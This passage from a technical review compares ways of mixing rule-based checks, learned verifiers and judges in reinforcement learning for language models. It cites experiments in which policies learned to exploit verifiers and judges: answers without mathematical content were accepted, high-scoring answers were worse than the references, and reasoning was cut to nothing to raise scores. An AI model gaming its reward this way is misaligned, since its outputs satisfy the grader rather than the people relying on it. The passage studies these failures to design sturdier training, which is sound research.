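|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
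| Program only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the program | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the program | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the program | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO, ranking only accepted answers | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| HERO, ranking only rejected answers | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO in full | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The weighted sums did about as well as the program alone. With the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math, a single score has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences among the weighted sums are well within that margin, but HERO's lead of almost 12 points over the best of them is larger than that. Tao and colleagues do not say how they scaled the reward model's scores before adding them, and a different scale might have given a better result.

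Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Rejected answers include correct work in an unusual format and solutions that fail near the end, and the program treats them all alike. But the bands have to be narrow. Widening them from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the result on HardVerify-Math from 73.2% to 68.6%. With the half-and-half training set, 0.1 worked best. Using a reward model ten times larger slightly raised the score on the easy-to-check tests and slightly lowered it on HardVerify-Math.

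### When every answer fails the check

Some training systems discard groups in which the program rejects every answer. HERO keeps them, so the reward model's scores alone determine which answers become more likely. This can help if one of the answers is correct but in a format the program doesn't recognize, or if some are closer to a solution than others. It can also push the policy towards the kinds of wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

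The size of that push depends on how the run calculates advantages. Suppose the program rejects four answers whose learned scores are 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. The differences may be nothing but noise. With α = 0.1, HERO rescales them as follows:

| Learned score | HERO's reward | Advantage without division | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.34 |
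| 2.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| 2.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| 2.03 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +1.34 |

Scores of 2, 12, 22 and 32 would give the same rewards, because the rescaling removes the size of the differences. The narrow band is meant to keep the advantages small, and it does if they are not divided by the group's standard deviation. The largest advantage is then 0.10, compared with 0.50 in a group where the program alone accepts two answers out of four. With the division, these figures become 1.34 and 1.00. A narrower band would not lower the 1.34, because α cancels out.

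*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a general form of this result. After division by the group's standard deviation, the squared advantages add up to the same total however small the differences in reward are. If one answer in a group of eight scores slightly above seven equal ones, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, just as if it were the only correct answer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound for noisy rewards, under which halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the minimum noise in the update.

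In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found that this effect ruined training runs. The policy controlled an agent in a simulated household and received a large reward for completing a task, plus a small bonus for accurately predicting what it would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, only the bonuses differed, and the division raised these small differences to full strength. The agent learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth made no difference, but removing the division restored success to the level of training without the bonus. The experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show that HERO would fail in the same way, because Wang's bonus came from a fixed rule and Wang compared individual steps across attempts, which made the amplification stronger.

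*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation improved results when rewards were learned scores, which were continuous and noisy, but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in math. Bay and Yearick discuss Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but leaves out this division.

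Tao and colleagues do not say whether HERO divides by the standard deviation. They name GRPO as the algorithm, and its original version does. But if HERO did so, its prompt weights would have no effect when applied to the rewards as the formula states:

(w × r − w × mean) / (w × std) = (r − mean) / std

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out the same cancellation in another method that multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by one factor. Yet Tao and colleagues report that the weights raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math by 3.8 points. HERO may leave out the division, or it may apply the weights to the advantages afterwards, as the heading "Variance-aware advantage reweighting" suggests. The gain could also be due to chance variation between two runs. Anyone reproducing HERO has to settle whether the weights cancel, because that determines how much the reward model affects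 groups in which every answer fails.

HERO's results suggest that the reward model was useful in groups where every answer failed, since ranking rejected answers improved accuracy. But the ranking also operated in groups with some accepted answers, so the ablation does not show how much of the gain came from the all-fail groups. Tao and colleagues also measured how often the reward model ranked an accepted answer above a rejected one for the same prompt. The median across prompts was 92%, but for about one prompt in seven the ranking was close to chance. This test required both accepted and rejected answers, so it could not include prompts on which every answer failed.

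### Asking a verifier only after a rejection

Huang and colleagues studied the method that accepts an answer if either grader does. They ran the program first and used a language model to check only the answers the program rejected. They gave the language model the stored answer, which made its task easier than that of HERO's reward model. Calling the language model only after a rejection saves computing time and prevents a small model from overthinking simple correct answers and rejecting them.

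On a fixed set of answers, this design accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct ones than Math-Verify alone. On average, more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct, though on Skywork-OR1 about 95% were. With a small general-purpose model as the verifier, training Qwen2.5-7B with this reward raised average accuracy on six math tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Training took about a quarter longer.

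The run that used only the program did not catch up with more training. This conflicts with *Rate or Fate?* (2026), in which a simplified model of training predicts that, as long as J is above 0, errors in the reward only slow learning down. The conflict may arise because the prediction uses overall error rates. A program may have a high J on average and still reject every correct answer in a certain format. For problems that need that format, J is 0, and more training does not help.

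To improve the verifier, Huang and colleagues then trained the same small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the new version accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. They froze this verifier before training the policy.

At regular intervals during training, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled prompts. These grades gave an oracle reward, an estimate of what an accurate grader would have awarded. The oracle reward matched the training reward for about 450 steps, then fell while the training reward rose sharply. The policy had found answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The program correctly rejected these answers, but in this design rejected answers just go to the verifier.

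The same thing happened on two other sets of training problems. The table gives the best result from each run, so it does not show the full damage later in training.

| Training problems | Test | Before training | Program only | Program, then an existing verifier | Program, then the newly trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Six math tests | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six math tests | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
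| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

In the first row, the existing verifier is the general-purpose model before its extra training. In the other two rows, it is General-Verifier, which another team had trained to compare answers. General-Verifier was even more accurate on the fixed set than the new verifier, but the policy did not exploit it in these runs, so training a verifier does not always make it exploitable. As in Hong and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a fixed test predicted poorly how well a verifier would work as a reward.

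Huang and colleagues tested this weakness by giving verifiers 13 kinds of invalid answers to 471 problems. Extra training had raised the new verifier's acceptance rate for one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. The general-purpose model already accepted about a fifth of the answers of several kinds, although no exploitation appeared when it served as the reward. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the invalid answers this model accepts. A stronger policy might find them, so the stable run is limited evidence that the model is safe to use as a reward.

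Verifiers that return a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted no more than about 1% of the invalid answers in six representative categories. When it served as the second grader, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the policy reached 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 15.3% when the program was the only grader. A 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify was just as resistant, so model size does not explain the result. The difference could still come from the training data, which differed between verifiers.

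A better verifier can also replace the program altogether. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter verifier a Python interpreter and a unit converter so that it could calculate whether two expressions were equal. Policies trained on 42,000 math problems with this verifier as the only source of reward scored 1.7 to 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 than those trained with Math-Verify or with several other learned verifiers. The tools address calculation errors, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit the verifier in a longer run.

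### If the verifier changes during the run

HERO and the experiments by Huang and colleagues both kept the verifier fixed while the policy trained. But the reward formulas imply different outcomes if a co-trained verifier drifts.

Suppose the learned verifier starts giving every answer the same high score. If either grader can accept an answer, every reward becomes 1, and the policy stops learning even on problems where the rule-based check could still separate right answers from wrong ones. A weighted sum preserves the check's verdict because the equal scores cancel out. HERO's bands also preserve it, because every answer the check accepts earns 1 − β and every answer it rejects earns −α.

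Drift that favors a particular kind of wrong answer is more dangerous. HERO prevents such an answer from outranking one that the program accepts, while a weighted sum does so only if the program's weight is large enough relative to the range of the learned scores. When the program correctly rejects every answer in the group, the favored answer gets the highest reward under both formulas, so the stored answer offers no protection.

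## Choosing the share and the order of known-answer problems

Most open-ended prompts have no rule-based verdict to combine with the learned score, so known-answer problems can influence training only as separate prompts in the same run. The developer has to decide what share of the prompts will be known-answer problems, and whether these will come before the open-ended prompts or alongside them.

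### Three kinds of prompt in one batch

Lu and colleagues, at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, varied the share directly in *URPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base as both policy and verifier. Each batch had 256 prompts with eight outputs per prompt, and a single GRPO loop handled three kinds of data:

| Prompt | Role it trains | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math or code problem | Answering | Rule-based check |
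| Open-ended request | Answering | The model's own scores for its eight answers |
| Request with several ranked answers | Grading | Agreement with the trusted ranking |

Open-ended requests rely on the model's grading but don't train it, because GRPO uses the scores only to update the answers.

The model gives each of the ranked answers a score, and its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

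τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

A tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong. Suppose people have ranked three answers, with A best, B second and C worst. These make three pairs, and the reward depends on the model's scores as follows:

| Scores for A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 2 | right | right | right | 1 |
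| 9, 9, 2 | tied | right | right | 0.67 |
| 6, 9, 2 | wrong | right | right | 0.33 |
| 9, 9, 9 | tied | tied | tied | 0 |
| 2, 6, 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 |

Raising all three scores by the same amount doesn't change the reward, so the model can't get more reward by becoming lenient. It gets less reward for giving every answer a 9 than for confusing only A and B. The ranked answers therefore directly discourage saturation.

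However, τ depends only on the order of the scores, so the ranking reward doesn't teach the model how far apart they should be. Scores of 9, 8.9 and 2 earn the same reward as 9, 6 and 2. The spacing matters when the model scores its own open-ended answers, because GRPO uses the numbers themselves and would reward the middle answer in the first set almost as much as the best one.

### A warm-up without open-ended prompts

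For the first 100 steps, Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended prompts and trained the model only on known-answer problems and ranked answers. Both have rewards that don't depend on the model's own judgment. They wanted the model to judge reliably before they used its scores to reward open-ended answers.

The untrained model was a poor judge. It scored 57.22% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, while guessing would score about 50%. But Lu and colleagues report no run without the warm-up and no judging score at step 100, so it is unclear how much the warm-up helped or whether 100 steps were enough.

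### What the ratio changed

Lu and colleagues compared six mixes. Each ratio below lists ranked answers, known-answer problems, and open-ended prompts, in that order. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, and the math average covers six tests.

| Ratio | Share of known-answer problems | AlpacaEval | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| 1:1:1 | 33% | 44.84 | 35.66 |
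| 1:2:1 | 50% | 42.61 | 35.09 |
| 2:1:1 | 25% | 42.86 | 34.87 |
| 3:1:1 | 20% | 42.11 | 35.77 |
| 1:0:1 | 0% | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| 1:1:0 | 50% | 31.43 | 35.03 |

Known-answer problems improved the model's math. Training without them gave an average about 7 points lower than training with the 1:1:1 mix. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the model trained without them scored 72.63%, about 10 points lower than before this training, while the model trained with the 1:1:1 mix scored 91.96%.

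The known-answer problems made little difference to open-ended answers. The mix without them scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval, higher than three of the four mixes that contained all three kinds of data. Leaving out the open-ended prompts lowered the score to 31.43, about 10 points below the untrained model. Even the best mix gained only 3 points over the untrained model, so the open-ended prompts mainly prevented the loss that training without them caused.

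The four mixes with all three kinds of data differ too little to identify a best ratio. Their math averages lie within 0.9 points of one another. The 3:1:1 mix leads only because of AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam on which its advantage over 1:1:1 amounts to one problem. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so the lead of 1:1:1 there could also be chance. Any share from 20% to 50% seems to work about equally well in this setup. The results don't cover shares between 0% and 20%, where the minimum effective share might lie.

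The scores on RewardBench show what each kind of data contributed to grading. The mean covers four categories, two of which appear here:

| Training | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.60 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| 0:1:1 | 48.90 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| 1:0:1 | 71.71 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| 1:1:0 | 73.68 | 84.88 | 85.15 |
| 2:1:0 | 71.82 | 87.67 | 85.31 |
| Separate judge, ranked answers only | 63.82 | 86.84 | 83.55 |

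Without ranked answers, the model remained a weak judge at 62.39%, only about 5 points better than before training. Every mix that included them reached about 85%. Solving known-answer problems therefore did not by itself make the model a good judge. Known answers may still teach grading if they are used as labels for the model's verdicts. *URPO* never used them this way, but Liu and colleagues did, and their models became much better at grading math.

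Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning problems improve judging, because the 1:1:0 mix scored 1.6 points higher than a separate judge trained only on ranked answers. But the 1:0:1 mix, which had no reasoning problems, also scored 1.15 points higher than that judge, only 0.45 points below the 1:1:0 mix. In the reasoning category, where math practice would seem most likely to help, the 1:1:0 mix did slightly worse than both the 1:0:1 mix and the separate judge.

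Lu and colleagues do not report the two results that would matter most for co-training. One is an AlpacaEval score for the 0:1:1 mix, in which known-answer problems were the only outside check while the model rewarded its own open-ended answers. The other is a RewardBench score for 1:1:1, the mix they recommend. They present 85.15% as the judging score of their unified method, but that score comes from the 1:1:0 mix, in which the model never used its own scores as rewards.

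The 1:0:1 mix included self-rewarding, and its score of 84.70% suggests that the judge can stay accurate if trusted rankings remain in every batch. But Lu and colleagues compare only final scores. They don't show the judge's accuracy or the judge–truth gap during training, so we can't tell whether the judge was still improving or had improved and then drifted. RewardBench is also a fixed test, and Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model did well on such a test while training against it ruined the policy.

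Overall, *URPO* did better than GRPO with a separate, frozen judge, scoring 44.84 rather than 42.24 on AlpacaEval and averaging 35.66 rather than 32.66 in math. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval but nothing in math. The frozen-judge runs did not train the policy on ranked answers, so the extra data may explain some of the difference. The method also needed a capable starting model. When Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.1-8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed, so they switched to a version with extensive extra training on reasoning data.

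### Both kinds of reward, together or in sequence

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared joint training with training in two stages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with a rule-based check and on real user requests scored by a frozen reward model. They used online DPO instead of GRPO. In online DPO, the current policy writes the answers for each preference pair. Each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to a math problem, or the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a user request.

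The joint run drew on 100,000 math problems and 50,000 user requests. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the 2:1 ratio because about half of the math problems produced no usable pair. In the results below, GPT-4o judged the two open-ended tests:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
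| User requests only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| User requests, then math | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Math, then user requests | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Joint training kept nearly all the gain in math and did slightly better on open-ended tests than training on user requests alone. When the stages were separate, their order made a large difference. Training on math first and then on user requests left accuracy on MATH-500 at 33.3%, lower than before any training. With the opposite order, the math stage raised accuracy from 35.0% to 54.7%, and scores on both open-ended tests also rose.

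Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that math training also helps on open-ended tests because those tests contain some math and code. But more requests and longer training could explain much of the improvement over training on user requests alone. The run on user requests alone used only 1,000 requests for 1,500 steps, while the later stage of user requests had 100,000, and the combined runs could last up to 15,000 steps.

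The loss of math ability may also depend on the model and the training method. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw no such loss on MATH-500 in *Where and What to Reward?* when a chat stage followed a math stage. Joint training avoids having to predict whether a later stage will erase what the model learned in an earlier one. It also gave the best balance between math and open-ended tasks in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), where the open-ended rewards came from comparisons with reference answers instead of a learned judge. The mixed run averaged 51.9 on math tests, compared with 49.8 after training only on open-ended data. Its open-ended average was 30.7, compared with 22.6 after training only on math.

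### Saving learned rewards for the end

DeepSeek limited the time its reasoning model R1 spent training on learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used rules to reward answers to reasoning problems. The second lasted 1,700 steps and added general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared.

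They kept this phase short because longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward without doing what people want. In one run they show, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. They give similar general advice, and they limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps for tasks without a reliable reward.

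Over the whole second stage, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the AIME 2024 score from 78.1 to 79.8. So a model trained with learned rewards for a short period can improve greatly on open-ended tasks without getting worse at math. But the comparison covers all 1,700 steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the last 400. Guo and colleagues also don't compare 400 steps with other lengths, and a developer with a different reward model can't assume that 400 steps would be safe.

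ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, measured how long different rewards stayed useful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters on prompts from many domains. In one analysis, they followed test scores on tasks with three sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | How long test scores improved |
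|---|---|
| Programs, such as code tests | Throughout the run |
| Learned judge with a correct reference answer | Until about step 2,800 |
| Learned judge without a correct reference answer | Until about step 2,100, then they fell |

For tasks without a correct reference, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference that another reward model had chosen as the best of several answers from an earlier model. A score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the policy's answer was better than the reference. In an early run, about 90% of newly collected prompts received scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read high-scoring answers, they found that many exploited the judge and were worse than the references. The most severe cases had the highest scores.

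Shen and colleagues therefore started with code, gradually added math, and then used the full mix. They wanted the policy to learn from reliable rewards for longer and reach its best performance on open-ended tasks before it started to exploit the judge. They kept the known-answer problems when they added the other prompts, unlike Lanchantin and colleagues in their two-stage runs.

Shen and colleagues had a second reason for this order. Program-based rewards and judges with a correct reference answer gave clearly different scores even to answers with similar wording. The judge without a correct reference answer mostly distinguished answers whose wording differed greatly. They suspect that a policy which first learns from these coarse differences finds it harder to learn the finer ones later, but they didn't test this explanation separately from the effect of reward hacking.

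Training on code and math first improved the smaller model's overall score, and within 1,000 steps its coding score passed the level at which the ordinary run had stopped improving. The larger model benefited little. Shen and colleagues first selected prompts with low reward scores, which are harder to learn from and less prone to exploitation. This raised the larger model's overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Adding the new order raised it only to 35.4. Coding improved by a further 1.2 points and science and math by 1.1, but the score on unfamiliar kinds of tasks fell by 0.8. Choosing suitable prompts improved overall quality more than ordering them did.

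A developer can reduce the number of updates from learned rewards either by shortening the phase that uses them or by lowering the share of open-ended prompts. In a run of 1,700 steps, for example, a constant share of 25% gives as many open-ended prompts as 425 steps of only open-ended prompts. The two schedules may still have different effects. With a constant share, known-answer problems accompany every open-ended update, but the policy has the whole run to find the judge's weaknesses. With a late phase, it has less time, but it is more capable by then and may find weaknesses faster. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and at ByteDance don't separate these effects.

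### Why stability theory gives no ratio

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derive a limit on the ratio of generated to real examples for image generators and similar models that repeatedly retrain on a mix of both. If λ is the number of generated examples per real one, they prove that retraining is stable when λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2 and the initial model is good enough. Here ε measures how far the best possible model remains from the real data, and L and α describe the shape of the training objective. Even with ε = 0, the condition requires more than two-thirds of the examples to be real. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and one of their image generators remained stable with equal amounts of both. The limit also doesn't carry over to co-training, because their models learn to imitate real examples drawn from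 the distribution they should reproduce. A policy learns from rewards, and its known-answer problems can differ in kind from the other tasks it must learn, as math problems differ from essays. The theory also has no verifier that could drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) adds a reward model that selects the generated examples, and also proves stability results when some real data is mixed in. In its experiments, however, the process amplified the reward model's biases, which stability alone does not prevent.

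### Ratios with a changing verifier

*URPO* varied the mix while the model's grading was also changing, but the experiments on joint training and on the order of rewards used fixed reward models. No 2026 report seems to vary the share of known-answer problems while the verifier is still learning. Pan and colleagues updated their verifier during training, but they controlled the balance between right and wrong examples, and their method used no known answers.

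The closest experiment from 2026 is Chen and Pan's work on image generators. They varied the share of images that independent scorers graded instead of the generator's own judge. The generator made 12 images per prompt. With a target of one outside score per 16 images, the scorers graded three of the 12 images in about a quarter of the steps. With a target of one in 32, they did so in about an eighth. The run used these outside scores only in the steps where the judge had drifted most.

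With outside scores for one image in 16, the method did significantly better on two tests, with two different generators, than a version that used outside scores for every image. With one in 32, it still scored higher in all four comparisons, although the evidence shows only that it was not meaningfully worse. A small share of outside scores can therefore be enough. The version with full coverage also lacked the generator's own judge, which could evaluate images with different amounts of added noise, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer outside scores are better in themselves.

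The one-in-16 share is not a recommendation for co-training a language model. Chen and Pan let the judge change for only 250 steps and introduced the outside scores only after freezing the copy that supplied rewards. Those scores also rated the same kind of image the generator was learning to make, so they could correct the judge on the task itself. In a run that also trains on essays, math problems can't correct the judge's scoring of essays as directly.

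## Why the planned share is not the share that trains the model

When developers report a share of known-answer problems, they usually mean a share of prompts. But a prompt changes the policy only if the model's answers to it earn different rewards, and with right-or-wrong grading they often all earn the same reward. The effective share, counted only over prompts that change the policy, can therefore be much smaller than the planned share. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes such a case, in which Gnani.AI added math and multiple-choice questions to training against a learned judge.

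### Gains and losses from training against a judge

Gnani trained the judge first, mostly on pairs of answers in Indian languages that Google's Gemini Flash had labeled. The judge reads two answers, scores each for helpfulness and has to rank one above the other. It has 26 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of judging, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion. Gnani has not compared the judge's verdicts with human preferences in Indian languages.

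The policy then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so Gnani arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare only neighbors, which took 16. Each answer came first in one comparison and second in another, to offset any preference for a position. After 20 steps, scores had changed as follows:

| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
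| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Math, several tests | +2.7 |
| Copying a short answer from a passage, four tests | −24 to −38 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |

On the copying tests, the policy usually found the right words but put them in a sentence, which lowered their overlap with the stored answer. The loss in translation was more serious. When the task called for English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the Indian-language text. The reward included a term for consistent script, but it evidently did not prevent this failure.

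The judge also received only the policy's final answer, not its reasoning, so Gnani needed a separate rule for reasoning length. A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut the average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A rule that penalized any departure from a target length still shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on AIME competition problems by more than 25 points. Gnani finally chose a rule that penalizes reasoning only when it exceeds a generous limit.

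### How 30% became about 20%

Gnani then repeated the training with a new mixture. The judge graded responses to 70% of the prompts, and a program graded responses to the other 30%, which were math and multiple-choice questions. As in *DAPO*, the system discarded every group whose responses all received the same reward and sampled more prompts to fill the batch.

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and its 16 attempts are independent. They are all right with probability p^16 and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^16, so the probability that the system discards the group is:

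z(p) = p^16 + (1 − p)^16

| Success rate p | Probability of a discard |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.003% |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 19% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 85% |

Average accuracy on a set of problems is therefore a poor guide to how many groups the system will keep. If the policy solves every problem half the time, the system discards about one group in 33,000. If it solves half of the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, average accuracy is still 50%, but the system discards 85% of the groups.

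About 40% of Gnani's known-answer problems were ones that the model almost always solved or almost always missed. If nearly all the groups from these problems were unanimous and nearly all the others were mixed, about 40% of all groups would be lost. The measured loss was 35% to 49%.

No judge group was lost, because the forced rankings always produced some difference in reward. But that difference was not necessarily a useful signal. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that an open-ended prompt can also be such a poor match for the current policy that the judge can't tell its answers apart. If the judge has to rank them anyway, the policy trains on an arbitrary ranking. Gnani's filter removed known-answer groups without a signal but kept any judge groups that contained only noise.

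If w is the planned share of known-answer problems and d is the share of their groups that the system discards, then

effective share = w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w)

Out of 100 groups, 30 come from known-answer problems. At a discard rate of 42%, the middle of the reported range, 17.4 of them remain alongside 70 judge groups, so their effective share is 20%. At 35% the effective share is 22%, and at 49% it is 18%. Sampling more prompts in the same 70:30 ratio fills the batch but doesn't restore the 30% share, because the new known-answer groups are just as likely to be unanimous and therefore discarded.

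Solving the formula for w gives the planned share needed for an effective share s:

w = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.42, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58), or about 0.42. Gnani would have had to plan for a share of about 42% known-answer problems to train on 30%.

### The cost, and what the run can show

On 23 of 29 steps, the system had to generate a second batch of answers to replace the discarded groups. Each step took 2.27 times as long as in training with the judge alone, and Gnani stopped the run after thirty steps. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this way of filtering takes a lot of compute because the system recognizes a unanimous group only after generating all the answers.

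Gnani's monitoring did not detect the problem because it covered only the judge prompts, whose groups could not be unanimous. The final batch size would not have shown it either, because the system kept sampling until the batch was full.

Gnani's run does not test whether known-answer problems can prevent training against a judge from going wrong, though Gnani calls the mixture a failure. The mixture was badly built, and it ran for only thirty steps. An effective share of 20% is not necessarily too small, since *URPO* did about equally well with planned shares from 20% to 50%. Gnani also trained the judge beforehand rather than together with the policy, so the known answers could reward the policy but not correct the judge.

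In the end, Gnani used training without rewards to recover 81% of the losses across six tests. It trained the model from the judge-only run, on that model's own answers, to match the next-token probabilities of the model the run had started from. This kept most of the gains but lowered some other scores by a few points. The prompts were 29,988 math and multiple-choice questions, but this training did not use their stored answers.

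### Losses in other runs

Gnani's discard rate was not unusual. Bay and Yearick applied the same formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. The last column below shows what would remain of a planned 30% share if every open-ended group survived.

| Answers per group | Unanimous groups | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
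| 4 | 59% | 15% |
| 8 | 44% | 19% |
| 16 | 32% | 23% |
| 32 | 23% | 25% |
| 64 | 17% | 26% |

Changing the number of answers per group therefore changes the effective share even if the prompts stay the same. Larger groups lose fewer problems but take more compute to generate, and they still lose problems that the policy always solves or never solves. In the Big-Math data, the model got 11.2% of the problems right on all 64 attempts or wrong on all 64.

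*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) measured even larger losses in training runs with eight answers per group. Over the first 200 steps, only about 34% of groups had both right and wrong answers for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 44% to 49% for larger models. For the smallest model, 61% of groups were entirely wrong and 5% entirely right. The larger models had a higher proportion of entirely right groups.

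The amount of known-answer training lost also changes during a run. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of unanimous groups rose as the policy improved, because there were more problems that it solved on every attempt. A mixture with a fixed planned share can therefore lose much of its known-answer training late in a run, when the policy has had the most time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

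### Selecting problems by pass rate

The most direct remedy is to use problems that the policy solves only some of the time. If Gnani had kept only problems with success rates between 20% and 80%, the formula implies that it would have lost at most 2.8% of the groups. A planned share of 30% would then have given an effective share of more than 29%.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ranges on Qwen2.5-3B. The policy wrote 16 answers to each math problem, and the system kept the group only if the pass rate fell within the range. The scores are averages over five math tests:

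| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4 |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9 |

The differences between neighboring ranges may be due to chance. Groups in which every answer was wrong teach the policy almost nothing, yet the score fell to 24.9 when Bae and colleagues removed only those groups. Overall, scores were still higher with intermediate problems, and with a 7-billion-parameter model the 30% to 70% range also did better than no filter, scoring 41.8 compared with 39.6. The narrowest range needed so many extra answers that training took longer.

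A pass rate measured once soon goes out of date. Bae and colleagues filtered for problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. When they filtered only before training, using the initial model's pass rates, the policy scored 26.3, the same as without a filter. It scored 29.8 when they checked the pass rates throughout training.

Developers have tried several ways to keep the problems suited to the policy:

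- *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the data again with the current policy between major stages of training.
- *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes a problem once the policy solves it more than 80% of the time.
- *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses problems of medium difficulty with newly written answers, and checks the pass rate again after each use.
- *A-RSI* (2026) replaces its set of problems when fewer of them produce an update or when accuracy has risen enough.

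All of these methods measure difficulty from answers the policy has already written. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* instead predicts a problem's success rate before the policy answers it, which avoids much of the wasted generation. Predictions can go out of date too, so *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses a problem's history only to pick candidates, then checks them against the current policy before generating full groups.

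Filtering is useful for problems used to reward the policy, but the problems it removes can still help test the verifier. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every approval by the verifier is a mistake. A developer who applies the same filter for both purposes would lose some of the clearest evidence that the verifier is too lenient.

### Restoring the planned share

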